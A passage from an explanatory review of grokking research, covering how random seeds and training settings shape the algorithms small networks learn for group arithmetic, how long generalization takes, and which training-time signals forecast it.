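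The matrix-free coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0 percent for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. Roughly half of its guarantees were near 100 percent, and the others were zero. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing all pairs.

Wu and colleagues found that 45 networks departed from their account, either because the neurons did not share one list of numbers or because some of the required pairs of points were missing. The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent. Networks without a shared list also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that their starting weights led them to a poorer solution. So the starting weights affected both which representations a network used and how neatly its neurons fitted together.

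The proofs are useful as a test of the explanation. They weren't needed to check the networks' accuracy, since testing every pair takes about two seconds. Both earlier accounts were plausible because they fit what researchers had measured. A strong guarantee requires the explanation to account for nearly everything in the weights that affects the answers, so if a part is missing, the guarantee is poor. All 100 networks had neurons of the kinds that Chughtai and Stander had described, so without the proofs, researchers would probably have thought they understood the 45 unusual networks.

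A failed proof is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues had to turn Stander and colleagues' verbal account into exact assumptions, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. The zero for the coset account therefore shows that it is incomplete rather than false. Wu and colleagues' own account also did less well on other groups, with 48 percent of networks departing from it for shuffles of four objects and 78 percent for the even shuffles of five.

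### Why some components are more common

The new account also suggests why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' survey learned some representations in more seeds than others. Wu and colleagues propose that the difference depends on the number of points in the smallest suitable set, which determines how many neurons a complete circuit needs. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often, but matrix size could not explain why the standard representation was more common than its sign-multiplied version, since both have 4 × 4 matrices.

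| Representation | Matrix size | Points | Neurons needed | In 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 | very common |
| standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 | very common |
| first 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 | less common |
| standard times sign | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 | less common |
| second 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | 12 | 144 | less common |
| 6 × 6 | 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

(The sign needs only two neurons because a shortcut is available for single numbers.)

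Wu and colleagues report that the two rankings agree exactly. The agreement is most convincing at the ends of the table, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the three middle representations as about equally common. The networks had only 128 neurons, too few for a complete circuit for either the 6 × 6 representation or the second 5 × 5 representation. Some networks still learned the second 5 × 5 representation, so by this count they must have used an incomplete circuit. Training wider networks would be a good test, since the 6 × 6 representation should start to appear if a lack of neurons excludes it.

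### Dihedral and other groups

McCracken and colleagues have extended their work on modular addition to other groups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* conjectures that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but leaves the question open for groups between modular addition and the symmetric group (all permutations of a set).

A dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections that leave a regular polygon looking the same, so the group for a 59-sided polygon has 118 elements. Combining rotations alone is equivalent to addition modulo 59, but once reflections are included, the order in which elements are combined matters. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report that the neurons of perceptrons concentrate on both exact and approximate cosets.

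A follow-up, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, also covers transformers and examines how neurons combine. It sorts the neurons into clusters with similar activity and finds that each cluster forms a Cayley graph, a diagram that links the elements of a group by repeatedly applying a few chosen operations. For modular addition with a single step size, this diagram is a circle. As in modular addition, each cluster narrows down the answer, the logits add up the results, and the number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically.

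In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) found that neurons responded only to exact cosets in networks trained on groups whose elements are lists of numbers, added position by position modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, (3, 4) + (5, 6) = (1, 3). A July 2026 paper on the even shuffles, listed by Mila, reports a generalization of Cayley graphs in which the points are cosets instead of single elements.

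The dihedral follow-up describes its algorithm as universal, which still allows large differences between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues also found one family of solutions in all their networks, including the dihedral ones, but they interpreted it as matrix multiplication, so the old disagreement extends to these groups. Wu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the neuron-level evidence in particular, because a network can consist almost entirely of coset neurons and still combine them in an unexpected way.

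### Counting symbols

A network's design can also limit which methods it can use on tasks outside group arithmetic. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), Behrens and colleagues study how attention and the layers after it contribute to counting. They prove that a small transformer with only one neuron after its attention layer can count how often a symbol occurs in a sequence, using a method they call relation-based counting.

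The method relies on attention to compare symbols. With T possible symbols, the embeddings in the proof give a score of T + 3 to a pair of identical symbols and T + 2 to a pair of different ones. For example, with three possible symbols, the first A in the sequence A B A gets scores of 6 (with itself), 5 and 6, for a total of 17. Every score is at least 5, and each match adds 1, so the neuron subtracts 3 × 5 = 15 and gets 2, the number of As.

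If attention is constant, its scores can't depend on whether the symbols match, so the later layers would have to tell the symbols apart. Constant attention restricts the available methods here much as it does in modular addition. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not how often training finds them or whether that depends on the seed.

### Grammar rules

The clearest effects of the seed outside arithmetic come from grammar. To turn "The child who can swim will win" into a question, English speakers follow a hierarchical rule and move "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler linear rule would move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Can the child who swim will win?" Both rules give the same question for short sentences such as "The child will win", so a network can do well on many sentences with either one.

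*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) tested networks on sentences for which the possible rules produce different questions. The first word of the question shows which verb the network moved. For a simple recurrent network with attention, first-word accuracy ranged from 17 to 90 percent across runs that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing the learning rate or the network's size also seemed to affect how it generalized, but the effects were hard to interpret.

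In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis tested the models in such runs every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on sentences like those in the training set was stable and nearly the same for all seeds. On sentences that separate the two rules, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and some on the linear one. Others kept switching between the two, and for some seeds this happened whatever the mix of training sentences.

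In a survey that examines only finished networks, the rule recorded for an oscillating run depends on when training stopped. Which rule a network learns also matters more here than in modular addition, because the two grammar rules produce different questions, while the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer for every input.

### Number circles in language models

Researchers have also found circular features in pretrained language models, where numbers, weekdays or months lie on circles. Large models can therefore develop these features from ordinary text, without being trained on arithmetic alone. But a single pretrained model comes from one training run, so studying it can't show whether another seed would have produced the same circles or used them in the same way.

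## Measured grokking times across seeds and settings

Two networks can learn the same algorithm but take very different amounts of time to learn it. Several researchers have therefore trained networks over a range of settings and recorded whether and when each one generalized.

### A sweep of 384 settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay together in perceptrons with two hidden layers. With two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), this made 384 combinations, each run with one seed for up to 150,000 training steps.

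Training broke down in 28 runs, which combined a high learning rate with low weight decay. Of the other 356 runs, 297 reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs and 59 did not. The grokking delay ranged from 100 steps to over 100,000.

Kataria fitted a power law to the grokking times of the 297 runs:

$$T_{\text{grok}}\approx\frac{C}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\sqrt{\eta}\;H^{0.27}}$$

Here D is the training fraction, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate, H the width and C a constant. All four settings are in the denominator, so increasing any of them makes grokking come sooner. Doubling the training fraction divides the grokking time by 2^2.04, or about 4.1, while doubling the width divides it by only 1.2. If a network takes 20,000 steps with 30 percent of the table, it should take about 4,900 with 60 percent. A network twice as wide should take about 16,600. (The wider network also needs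 about four times as much computation per step, so it costs more to train overall.)

| Setting | Range tested | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| training fraction | 0.3 to 0.97 | 4.1 | 11 |
| weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Over the ranges in the sweep, training fraction and weight decay matter about equally. Kataria concludes that data matters most, which is true per doubling. But a training fraction above one half can't be doubled, whereas weight decay can easily be raised thirtyfold.

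The law explains 73 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. Adding terms for pairs of settings raises this to 82 percent. One of these terms shows that weight decay has less effect when there is more training data. Kataria describes three others in ways that contradict their fitted signs. For example, Kataria writes that a higher learning rate helps more at high training fractions, but the term is positive, which means it helps less.

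To test how well the fuller formula predicts new settings, Kataria left out all runs at one value of a setting, refitted the formula and predicted the missing runs. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. One in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on which setting was left out.

### Unfinished runs

A power law fitted only to runs that grokked leaves out the slowest runs, and so does any average of grokking times. In an invented example, ten runs each have a budget of 150,000 steps. Eight grok, after 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 20 and 60 thousand steps, and two have not grokked by the end.

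- The mean of the eight finished runs is 18,000 steps.
- The median of all ten is 13,000, halfway between the fifth and sixth runs. It doesn't matter how long the unfinished runs would have taken, as long as fewer than half are unfinished.
- The mean of all ten is at least 44,400, because the two unfinished runs would have taken at least 150,000 steps each. If they would never have grokked, there is no mean.

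Leaving out unfinished runs can reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa report a mean delay of 72,000 steps for perceptrons with two hidden layers and 33,333 for those with eight, but these means cover only the runs that finished, which were four of the five shallow networks and three of the five deep ones. Counting all five runs in each group, the median delay is 32,000 steps for the shallow networks and 48,000 for the deep ones.

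Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times that may be cut short, as in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026). An unfinished run is called censored. All we know about it is that its grokking time is longer than the time it ran. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses this partial information to estimate the share of runs that have not grokked by step t:

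$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

At each step t_j where at least one run groks, d_j is the number of runs that grok and n_j is the number that were still running and had not yet grokked. Suppose the run that grokked at 14,000 steps had instead crashed at 13,000. Five of the ten runs had grokked by then, so the estimated share that had not grokked is 50 percent. Four runs are left when the next one groks at 20,000, which lowers the estimate to 0.5 × 3/4, or 37.5 percent. Excluding the crashed run would give 33 percent, and counting it as a run that never grokked would give 40 percent.

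The method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when it would have grokked, a condition that *NeuralSurv* (2025) calls noninformative censoring. This condition holds when runs stop at a fixed budget but may fail when they stop because training broke down. That is a problem for Kataria's sweep, where all 28 broken runs came from one region of the settings.

Kataria fit a survival model to all 356 completed runs, and the four settings had effects in the same direction as in the power law. Given two runs, the model correctly predicted which would grok first about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimated hazard, which is the rate at which runs that have not yet grokked do so, rose slowly, by about 32 percent for each doubling of the step count. Kataria takes this as a sign that the transition speeds up once it has begun, but the hazard only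 describes when runs reach the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the transition speeds up within a run.

In Kataria's sweep, at least 105 of the 297 runs that grokked had a weight decay below 1.0, since only 192 of the 384 settings had a weight decay of 1.0 or more. Even at 0.1, the lowest value, the grok-rate (the share of runs that generalize within the training budget) was a little under 60 percent. These results conflict with Kataria's claim that a weight decay below about 1.0 suppresses generalization however long training lasts. The sweep also can't show what longer training would have done, because every run had the same budget. One of Manir and Rupa's shallow networks grokked at step 212,000, which would have been too late to count in Kataria's sweep.

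The missing runs probably also distort the power law. Most of them used low weight decay, so the fitted exponent of 0.64 probably understates how much weight decay matters.

### Training fraction

Near the smallest training fraction that still works, grokking time rises much faster than Kataria's law predicts. Under the law, reducing the training fraction from 30 to 25 percent of the table should multiply the grokking time by 1.45. Power and colleagues found a factor of five to eight over the same range on their table of permutations of five objects. Their task and network were different, but an average slope over a wide range can easily understate the steepness at one end.

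Ootani found a similarly steep part in the grok-rate. The task was to compute a × b + c × d modulo 7, 9 or 10 from four digits, which gives 10,000 possible inputs.

| Modulus | 5% of inputs | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9 | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In a larger test with modulus 10, four of ten seeds grokked when trained on 20 percent of the inputs, and all ten did when trained on 30 percent. The seed therefore determines whether a run groks only in a narrow band of training fractions, since nearly every run fails below that band and succeeds above it.

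The table also shows that a larger modulus needs more data. With 20 percent of the inputs, raising the modulus from 8 to 10 lowered the grok-rate from ten runs out of ten to four. Replacing the formula with (a + b) × (c + d) changed the grok-rate by at most one run. The pattern has exceptions. On a three-digit task with 30 percent of the inputs, no run grokked modulo 5 and every run grokked modulo 6. Ootani attributes this to moduli that divide ten evenly, as 5 does.

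*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the mean delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127, with seven seeds for each modulus. This is compatible with Ootani's apparently opposite result, because Ootani's inputs are always digits from 0 to 9, so a larger modulus adds possible answers without adding inputs. In ordinary modular addition, the table also grows, from 2,809 pairs at p = 53 to 16,129 at p = 127, so the same training fraction contains many more examples.

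Ootani also tested whether success depends on the number of training examples or on the share of possible inputs they cover. A single network trained on 160 examples of a × b + c × d modulo 10, or 1.6 percent of the possible inputs, failed with all ten seeds. Ootani then split the task between two networks, one for multiplying and one for adding, and trained each on 80 examples, or 80 percent of its possible inputs. At the better of two weight decays, the pair succeeded with all ten seeds. However, much of this success was memorization. With most seeds, the adding network did far better on sums from its training set than on new ones.

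### Weight decay and learning rate

In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues drew a phase diagram of grokking, a map of which training settings lead to which outcome. It has the four regions that Tian and colleagues later used as categories: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. Ootani cites it for the effect of training-set size, but a change in weight decay can also move a network from one region to another. Manir and Rupa trained perceptrons with four hidden layers at seven strengths of weight decay, with three seeds each:

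| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none | memorization |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | mostly memorization |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | grokking |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | grokking |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | grokking |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | none | confusion |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | none | confusion |

Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, shortened the delay almost ninefold. At 0.002, double the fastest setting, the networks didn't fit even the training pairs within the 60,000 steps allowed for this. Only one run grokked at 0.00005, just before its budget of 400,000 steps ran out, so the border between grokking and memorization depends on the budget.

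Ootani found the same rise and fall in a much smaller transformer trained on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 10. The grok-rate was 20 percent without weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Ootani describes these as rates over ten seeds, but ten runs can't give 27 percent. That figure matches the 81 successes in 300 runs from the experiment on processor threads, which used the same weight decay. The 90 percent is also uncertain, because a plot in the same paper shows all ten seeds grokking at that setting, and 86 of 100 did in a separate batch.

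These numbers can't be compared directly across studies, because the effect of weight decay depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Manir and Rupa trained their perceptrons with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights. Their transformers, like Kataria's and Ootani's networks, used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Manir and Rupa's transformers failed to grok at a weight decay of 0.01 but grokked with all three seeds at 5.0, 2,500 times the value that stopped the perceptrons from learning.

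Changing only the optimizer can also prevent grokking. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Under AdamW, the network grokked with all three seeds, but under plain SGD it did not even fit its training pairs in 20,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues also measured how the delay depends on each setting in one-layer transformers. Doubling the learning rate roughly halved the delay, and doubling the weight decay divided it by 2.4. Under Kataria's law, the same changes divide the grokking time by only 1.4 and 1.6. The difference may come partly from the slow runs missing from Kataria's fit, and partly from Kataria's use of grokking times rather than delays. The two studies also used different kinds of network, so neither pair of numbers is a general constant.

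### Depth, activation and architecture

Manir and Rupa report that depth has an irregular effect. Most of their perceptrons with two hidden layers grokked, none of the five with four layers did, and three of the five with eight layers did. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide, and they had connections that skip layers and a step that rescales the activity between layers, both of which make deep networks easier to train. Because these changes were made together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

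The five four-layer networks that failed had a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002, and they never fitted their training pairs. In other experiments, four-layer perceptrons with twice the width, three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay grokked with all five seeds. The failures therefore belong to the confusion region and are weak evidence about the effect of depth.

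Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found that a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97 grokked with the same long plateau and sudden rise as a two-layer one. After training, skipping the attention heads in the middle third of the layers hardly affected accuracy, so the network was effectively shallower than its 48 layers.

The best activation function also differed between the two settings for four-layer perceptrons. An activation function is the nonlinear function, such as ReLU, applied to each neuron's input.

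| Activation | Original settings | Wider, with less weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| tanh (an S-shaped curve) | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

The results in the middle column alone would suggest that GELU prevents grokking, while those in the other column make it look like the best choice by far. GELU was also about four times as fast as ReLU on multiplication modulo 97.

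Manir and Rupa's comparison of transformers with perceptrons shows that averages over a few seeds can mislead. At their initial settings, all ten networks grokked, with a mean delay of 50,800 steps for the transformers and 45,600 for the perceptrons. They then searched for the best weight decay for each design, using three seeds per value. For the transformer, 5.0 looked best, with a mean delay of 24,000 steps. But when they trained five seeds at 5.0, the mean was 50,800 steps, the same as at the original value of 1.0.

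The perceptrons did grok sooner, at 26,800 steps, which widened the gap between the designs from a factor of 1.11 to 1.90. Manir and Rupa attribute the earlier, smaller gap to a poor weight decay in their first transformers. That can't be right, because a poor weight decay would have slowed the transformers and made the gap larger, and the new weight decay did not lower their five-seed mean.

### Model size

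Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime, using half of each table. They ran ten seeds for each of 1,736 combinations of width and modulus. Of the 17,360 runs, 13,407 generalized after a delay, 3,583 generalized without one, and 370 were unresolved.

For a given modulus, the smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the rest. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, and still larger ones grokked. These outcomes correspond to the confusion, comprehension and grokking phases of the phase diagram. Song and Ye link the start of grokking to the size at which memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.

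A larger network can therefore have a longer delay and still generalize sooner. In Song and Ye's fit, the number of epochs (passes through the training set) needed to generalize is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters. The parameter count grows almost as the square of the width, so doubling the width makes generalization about four times as fast. Kataria found that doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast. Many of Song and Ye's networks were much narrower than Kataria's, so extra width may help most when a network is barely large enough for the task.

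Song and Ye count a network size as consistently grokking if all ten seeds have a delay of at least one epoch, which is only 13 training steps for p = 113. Their measurements also favour short delays because they measured training accuracy with dropout on, which randomly switches off part of the network, but turned it off for unseen pairs. A network could therefore reach the threshold on unseen pairs first just because dropout was off for that test.

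Delays became less common as the modulus grew. For p = 199, 157 of 190 runs generalized without a delay, and no network size showed a delay on all ten seeds. This fits the shorter delays in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, since both studies had more training pairs at larger moduli.

Song and Ye counted runs that never reached the threshold on unseen pairs as neither delayed nor immediate. Because of these unresolved runs, they could not use the mean or median delay to find the size at which grokking begins for any of the ten moduli in their main comparison. They also call their results on depth inconclusive, because only two of the depth comparisons gave both numbers they needed.

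### How much comes from settings and how much from seeds

Where grokking is reliable, settings affect its timing far more than seeds do. Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each. In the median setting, the standard deviation of the grokking time was 8 percent of the mean. The power law predicts that grokking takes about 770 times as long in the slowest corner of the sweep as in the fastest. Kataria estimates that differences in the starting weights account for only 1 to 2 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time.

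Most of the variance the power law leaves unexplained must therefore have another source. Kataria attributes 13 percentage points of it to settings outside the sweep, but settings that were the same in every run can't make the runs differ. A simple power law is probably too crude a description.

Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers, where delays differed by a factor of 41 across settings and by about 20 percent among runs with the same settings. They predicted the delays of 26 runs at new settings with an average error of 17.7 percent, using the settings and the size of the weights when the network had fitted its training set. Since the seed alone causes about as much variation, a much better prediction would need more information about the individual run.

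Seeds matter much more near the edge of the region where networks grok. Kataria gives a maximum spread of 18 percent, for a setting with low weight decay and a low learning rate. That figure probably understates the effect. The paper's table of repeats has no row for that setting, and the slowest setting listed took only about 13,000 steps on average, far below the limit of 150,000. The table also lists a 68 percent spread for a setting with the highest weight decay, where one of the five seeds failed to grok. The other four took only a few hundred steps, so the absolute spread was small, but the failure shows that seeds can also matter when weight decay is strong.

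Manir and Rupa trained on only 20 percent of the addition table. At a single setting, the grokking delays of their two-layer perceptrons ranged from 20,000 to more than 398,000 steps. In their four-layer perceptrons, which had less weight decay, the five delays were between 40,000 and 54,000 steps. Both groups used the same training split, so how much the starting weights matter depends on the other settings.

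The split and order of the examples can also matter. In Ootani's experiments, where the seed changes only these two things, accuracy jumped anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760 across ten seeds, at the weight decay where grokking was most reliable. Rounding errors can matter too, since moving 100 runs from a CPU to a GPU with the same seeds changed whether 19 of them grokked, though the overall rate barely changed.

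Deciding whether a setting groks at all takes more seeds than estimating a typical delay far from the boundary between grokking and not grokking. Ootani estimates that a grok-rate from ten seeds has a margin of error of 15 to 30 percentage points, so ten seeds can distinguish a rate of 20 percent from 90 percent, but not from 27 percent. Song and Ye found that using five seeds instead of ten would have changed the classification of 76 of their 1,736 combinations of width and modulus. In one of these, at p = 199, the first five seeds all had a delay, but three of the last five did not.

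## Signs during training of when a run will generalize

Two runs with the same settings can look alike once they have memorized their training pairs, even if one is about to generalize and the other needs another 100,000 steps. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that change during training while accuracy on unseen pairs is still flat.

A signal that precedes generalization may not help predict when it will happen. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), all 179 runs that grokked had memorized their training set first, but every run of a given task memorized at the same checkpoint, so the time of memorization could not predict which run would grok first. The paper's own signal, a form of synchronization inside the network, did little better. In eight of nine tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more across seeds than the grokking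 time did, so adding the average gap to the time of the signal would have given a worse prediction than always guessing the average grokking time.

A good forecast should therefore come early and either predict when a run will generalize or distinguish runs that will generalize from those that never will.

### Progress measures and three phases

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the clock algorithm to find out what happens during the plateau. They took the five frequencies of their finished transformer and went back to copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, they computed two progress measures:

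- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only the waves in a + b at those five frequencies. It falls as the network gets better at adding, even if memorized answers still drown out the result.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose those five frequencies. It stays low in a network that has merely memorized the pairs, and rises as the network comes to depend on the clock.

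The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the clock, even on the training pairs. The weights shrink slowly in this phase and much faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution. The sudden jump in accuracy comes after the network has built most of the circuit.

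The runs with the other four seeds went through the same phases and had similar curves. All five networks finished memorizing at about the same step, so the differences in grokking time arose during circuit formation and cleanup, although the starting weights may have caused them.

These measures explain grokking in hindsight. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody knows the five frequencies while the run is still going. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest. But they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come, and they list this as future work.

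They also show one run without weight decay, in which the network never generalized and its excluded loss did not rise. This suggests that excluded loss can be used to distinguish runs that generalize from runs that don't, but the failed run also differed in its weight decay setting. A harder test would compare runs that differ only in the seed.

### Maps of many training runs

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for patterns across seeds without first working out the network's algorithm. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a process moves between a few unseen states with fixed probabilities, and that measurements have different typical values in each state. They fitted the model to measurements from many runs and used it to assign each checkpoint to a state, so every run could be described as a path through the same set of states.

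The researchers trained networks with 40 random seeds per task and measured 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. The tasks were addition modulo 113 (with Nanda and colleagues' setup), sparse parities, where only 3 of 40 input bits matter, and image classification.

In modular addition, all runs started in the same state, which included memorization. The fastest went straight from there to a state with low loss on unseen pairs, while slower ones first passed through one or two extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detour states. When the fast runs left the starting state, their weights shrank by 1.68 standard deviations. When runs left it for a detour state, their weights shrank by either less (0.59) or more (2.08).

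Hu and colleagues then fitted a linear formula that gives the time to reach 90 percent accuracy from the share of the run spent in each state. It explained 97.7 percent of the variance in that time for modular addition and 96.1 percent for sparse parities. They point out that this is not a forecast, because the formula uses data from the whole run.

The high figures may also come partly from the method, because a slow run necessarily spends more of its time in the states that precede generalization. For modular addition, the formula's coefficients were 0.98 for the starting state, 1.19 and 0.95 for the two detours, and close to zero for the other three states. Time in a detour thus counted about as much as time in the starting state, which every run visits, so the formula seems largely to add up the time before generalization.

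The fork is a more promising sign because it comes soon after memorization, so the state that a run enters next might predict whether it will be slow to generalize. Hu and colleagues did not test this on new runs. Their formula also can't cover runs that never generalize, because those runs have no generalization time to predict.

Detours depend on the training setup as well as the seed. With layer normalization (a step that rescales activity inside the network) and smaller batches, the transformer learned modular addition about 30 times faster, and all seeds followed a single path. Removing two stabilizing features from an image classifier had the opposite effect. Runs that took the direct route needed 3,530 steps on average, while those that entered a detour needed 7,260. *PolyPythias* (2025) applied the same kind of map to fifty language-model training runs and found mostly single paths,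 with two seeds of one model size among the exceptions.

### Oscillations in the early loss

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, proposed a signal that takes much less computation to measure. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on permutations of five objects, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. A map of this energy over the grid resembled a map of accuracy on unseen pairs at step 10,000.

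The signal concerns whether a run will generalize, not when, and the grid included runs that failed to. But the runs used different settings, so the oscillations may only reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which also affect generalization. The comparison doesn't show that oscillations can distinguish a seed that generalizes from one that doesn't at the same setting. It also counts every run that generalized as grokking, even if it did so without a delay.

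Some of the runs counted as failures might have generalized with more training. Notsawo and colleagues decided when to give up on a run by fitting a formula for the usual generalization time at each training fraction and allowing 1,000 extra steps. For training on half the addition table, the formula gives about 1,500 steps, so they could stop a run after 2,500. But their own example of grokking at that training fraction took about 7,000 steps.

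Large oscillations are not necessary for grokking either. Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots, a related pattern in which training repeatedly becomes unstable and recovers.

### Distances between and within classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how the network arranges unseen inputs just before it computes the logits. All pairs with the same answer form a class. The measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

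$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of inputs from their own class centre}}.$$

If the class centres stay fixed and every input moves halfway to its centre, the ratio quadruples. Golwala raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. After choosing this threshold on a separate seed, Golwala tested it on eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, with 30 percent of the table used for training. Grokking here means 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs.

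| Seed | Flag (step) | Grokking (step) | Lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 500 |
| 1 | 4,400 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 5,900 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 4,700 | 800 |
| 42 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 123 | 4,100 | 5,200 | 1,100 |
| 777 | 3,900 | 5,100 | 1,200 |
| 9999 | 3,500 | 4,200 | 700 |

The ILDR flag came before grokking in all eight runs, by an average of 950 steps with a standard deviation of 250. The grokking times had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, so on these seeds, predicting that a run would grok 950 steps after the flag would have roughly halved the typical error compared with guessing the average grokking time.

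The results were less encouraging in a second experiment with five seeds, where the lead ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps. Its standard deviation was about 600 steps, compared with 720 for the grokking times. Golwala also tried stopping each run 200 steps after the flag, which saved 18.6 percent of the training on average. But accuracy on unseen pairs at that point was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 percent, so only one of the five networks had finished learning. Golwala concludes that ILDR does not predict how long full generalization will take.

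In four of the five runs, accuracy was already above 30 percent within 200 steps of the flag. Part of the lead is therefore the time accuracy takes to climb to 95 percent, when the change is also visible in the accuracy curve.

In single runs on other tasks, the lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for permutations of five objects. The lead disappeared with more training data. At a training fraction of 50 percent, the flag and grokking coincided, and at 40 percent the flag came 500 steps after grokking. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data is plentiful. But both networks had grokked by step 3,100, and the rule cannot flag a run before its baseline at step 3,000. An earlier baseline might have restored some of the lead.

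Every run that Golwala left alone grokked, so the experiments don't show whether ILDR stays low in a run that never generalizes. The only failures were two of the three runs in which Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth when the flag appeared. Those two had not generalized after 20,000 steps, so a flag doesn't guarantee that a run will generalize if the settings then change.

### Predicting the time

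Other signals also predict when a run will generalize only on the assumption that it will. Truong and colleagues calibrated their formula for the timing of grokking at one combination of settings and tested it on 46 runs at 14 others. All 46 runs grokked. One version of the formula needs no measurement from after memorization, so it can serve as a forecast. A second version needs the size of the weights after grokking, so it is useful only for comparison.

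*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts grokking from spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a network's internal variation. The entropy fell below a fixed threshold before grokking in all ten seeds of the main experiments. A fitted curve explained about 54 percent of the variance in when grokking occurred, and the paper recommends a prediction interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps. It also reports an average error of 4.1 percent, but for predictions made one step before grokking. A perceptron did not grok even though its entropy fell well below the threshold.

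### Alarms on runs that did not grok

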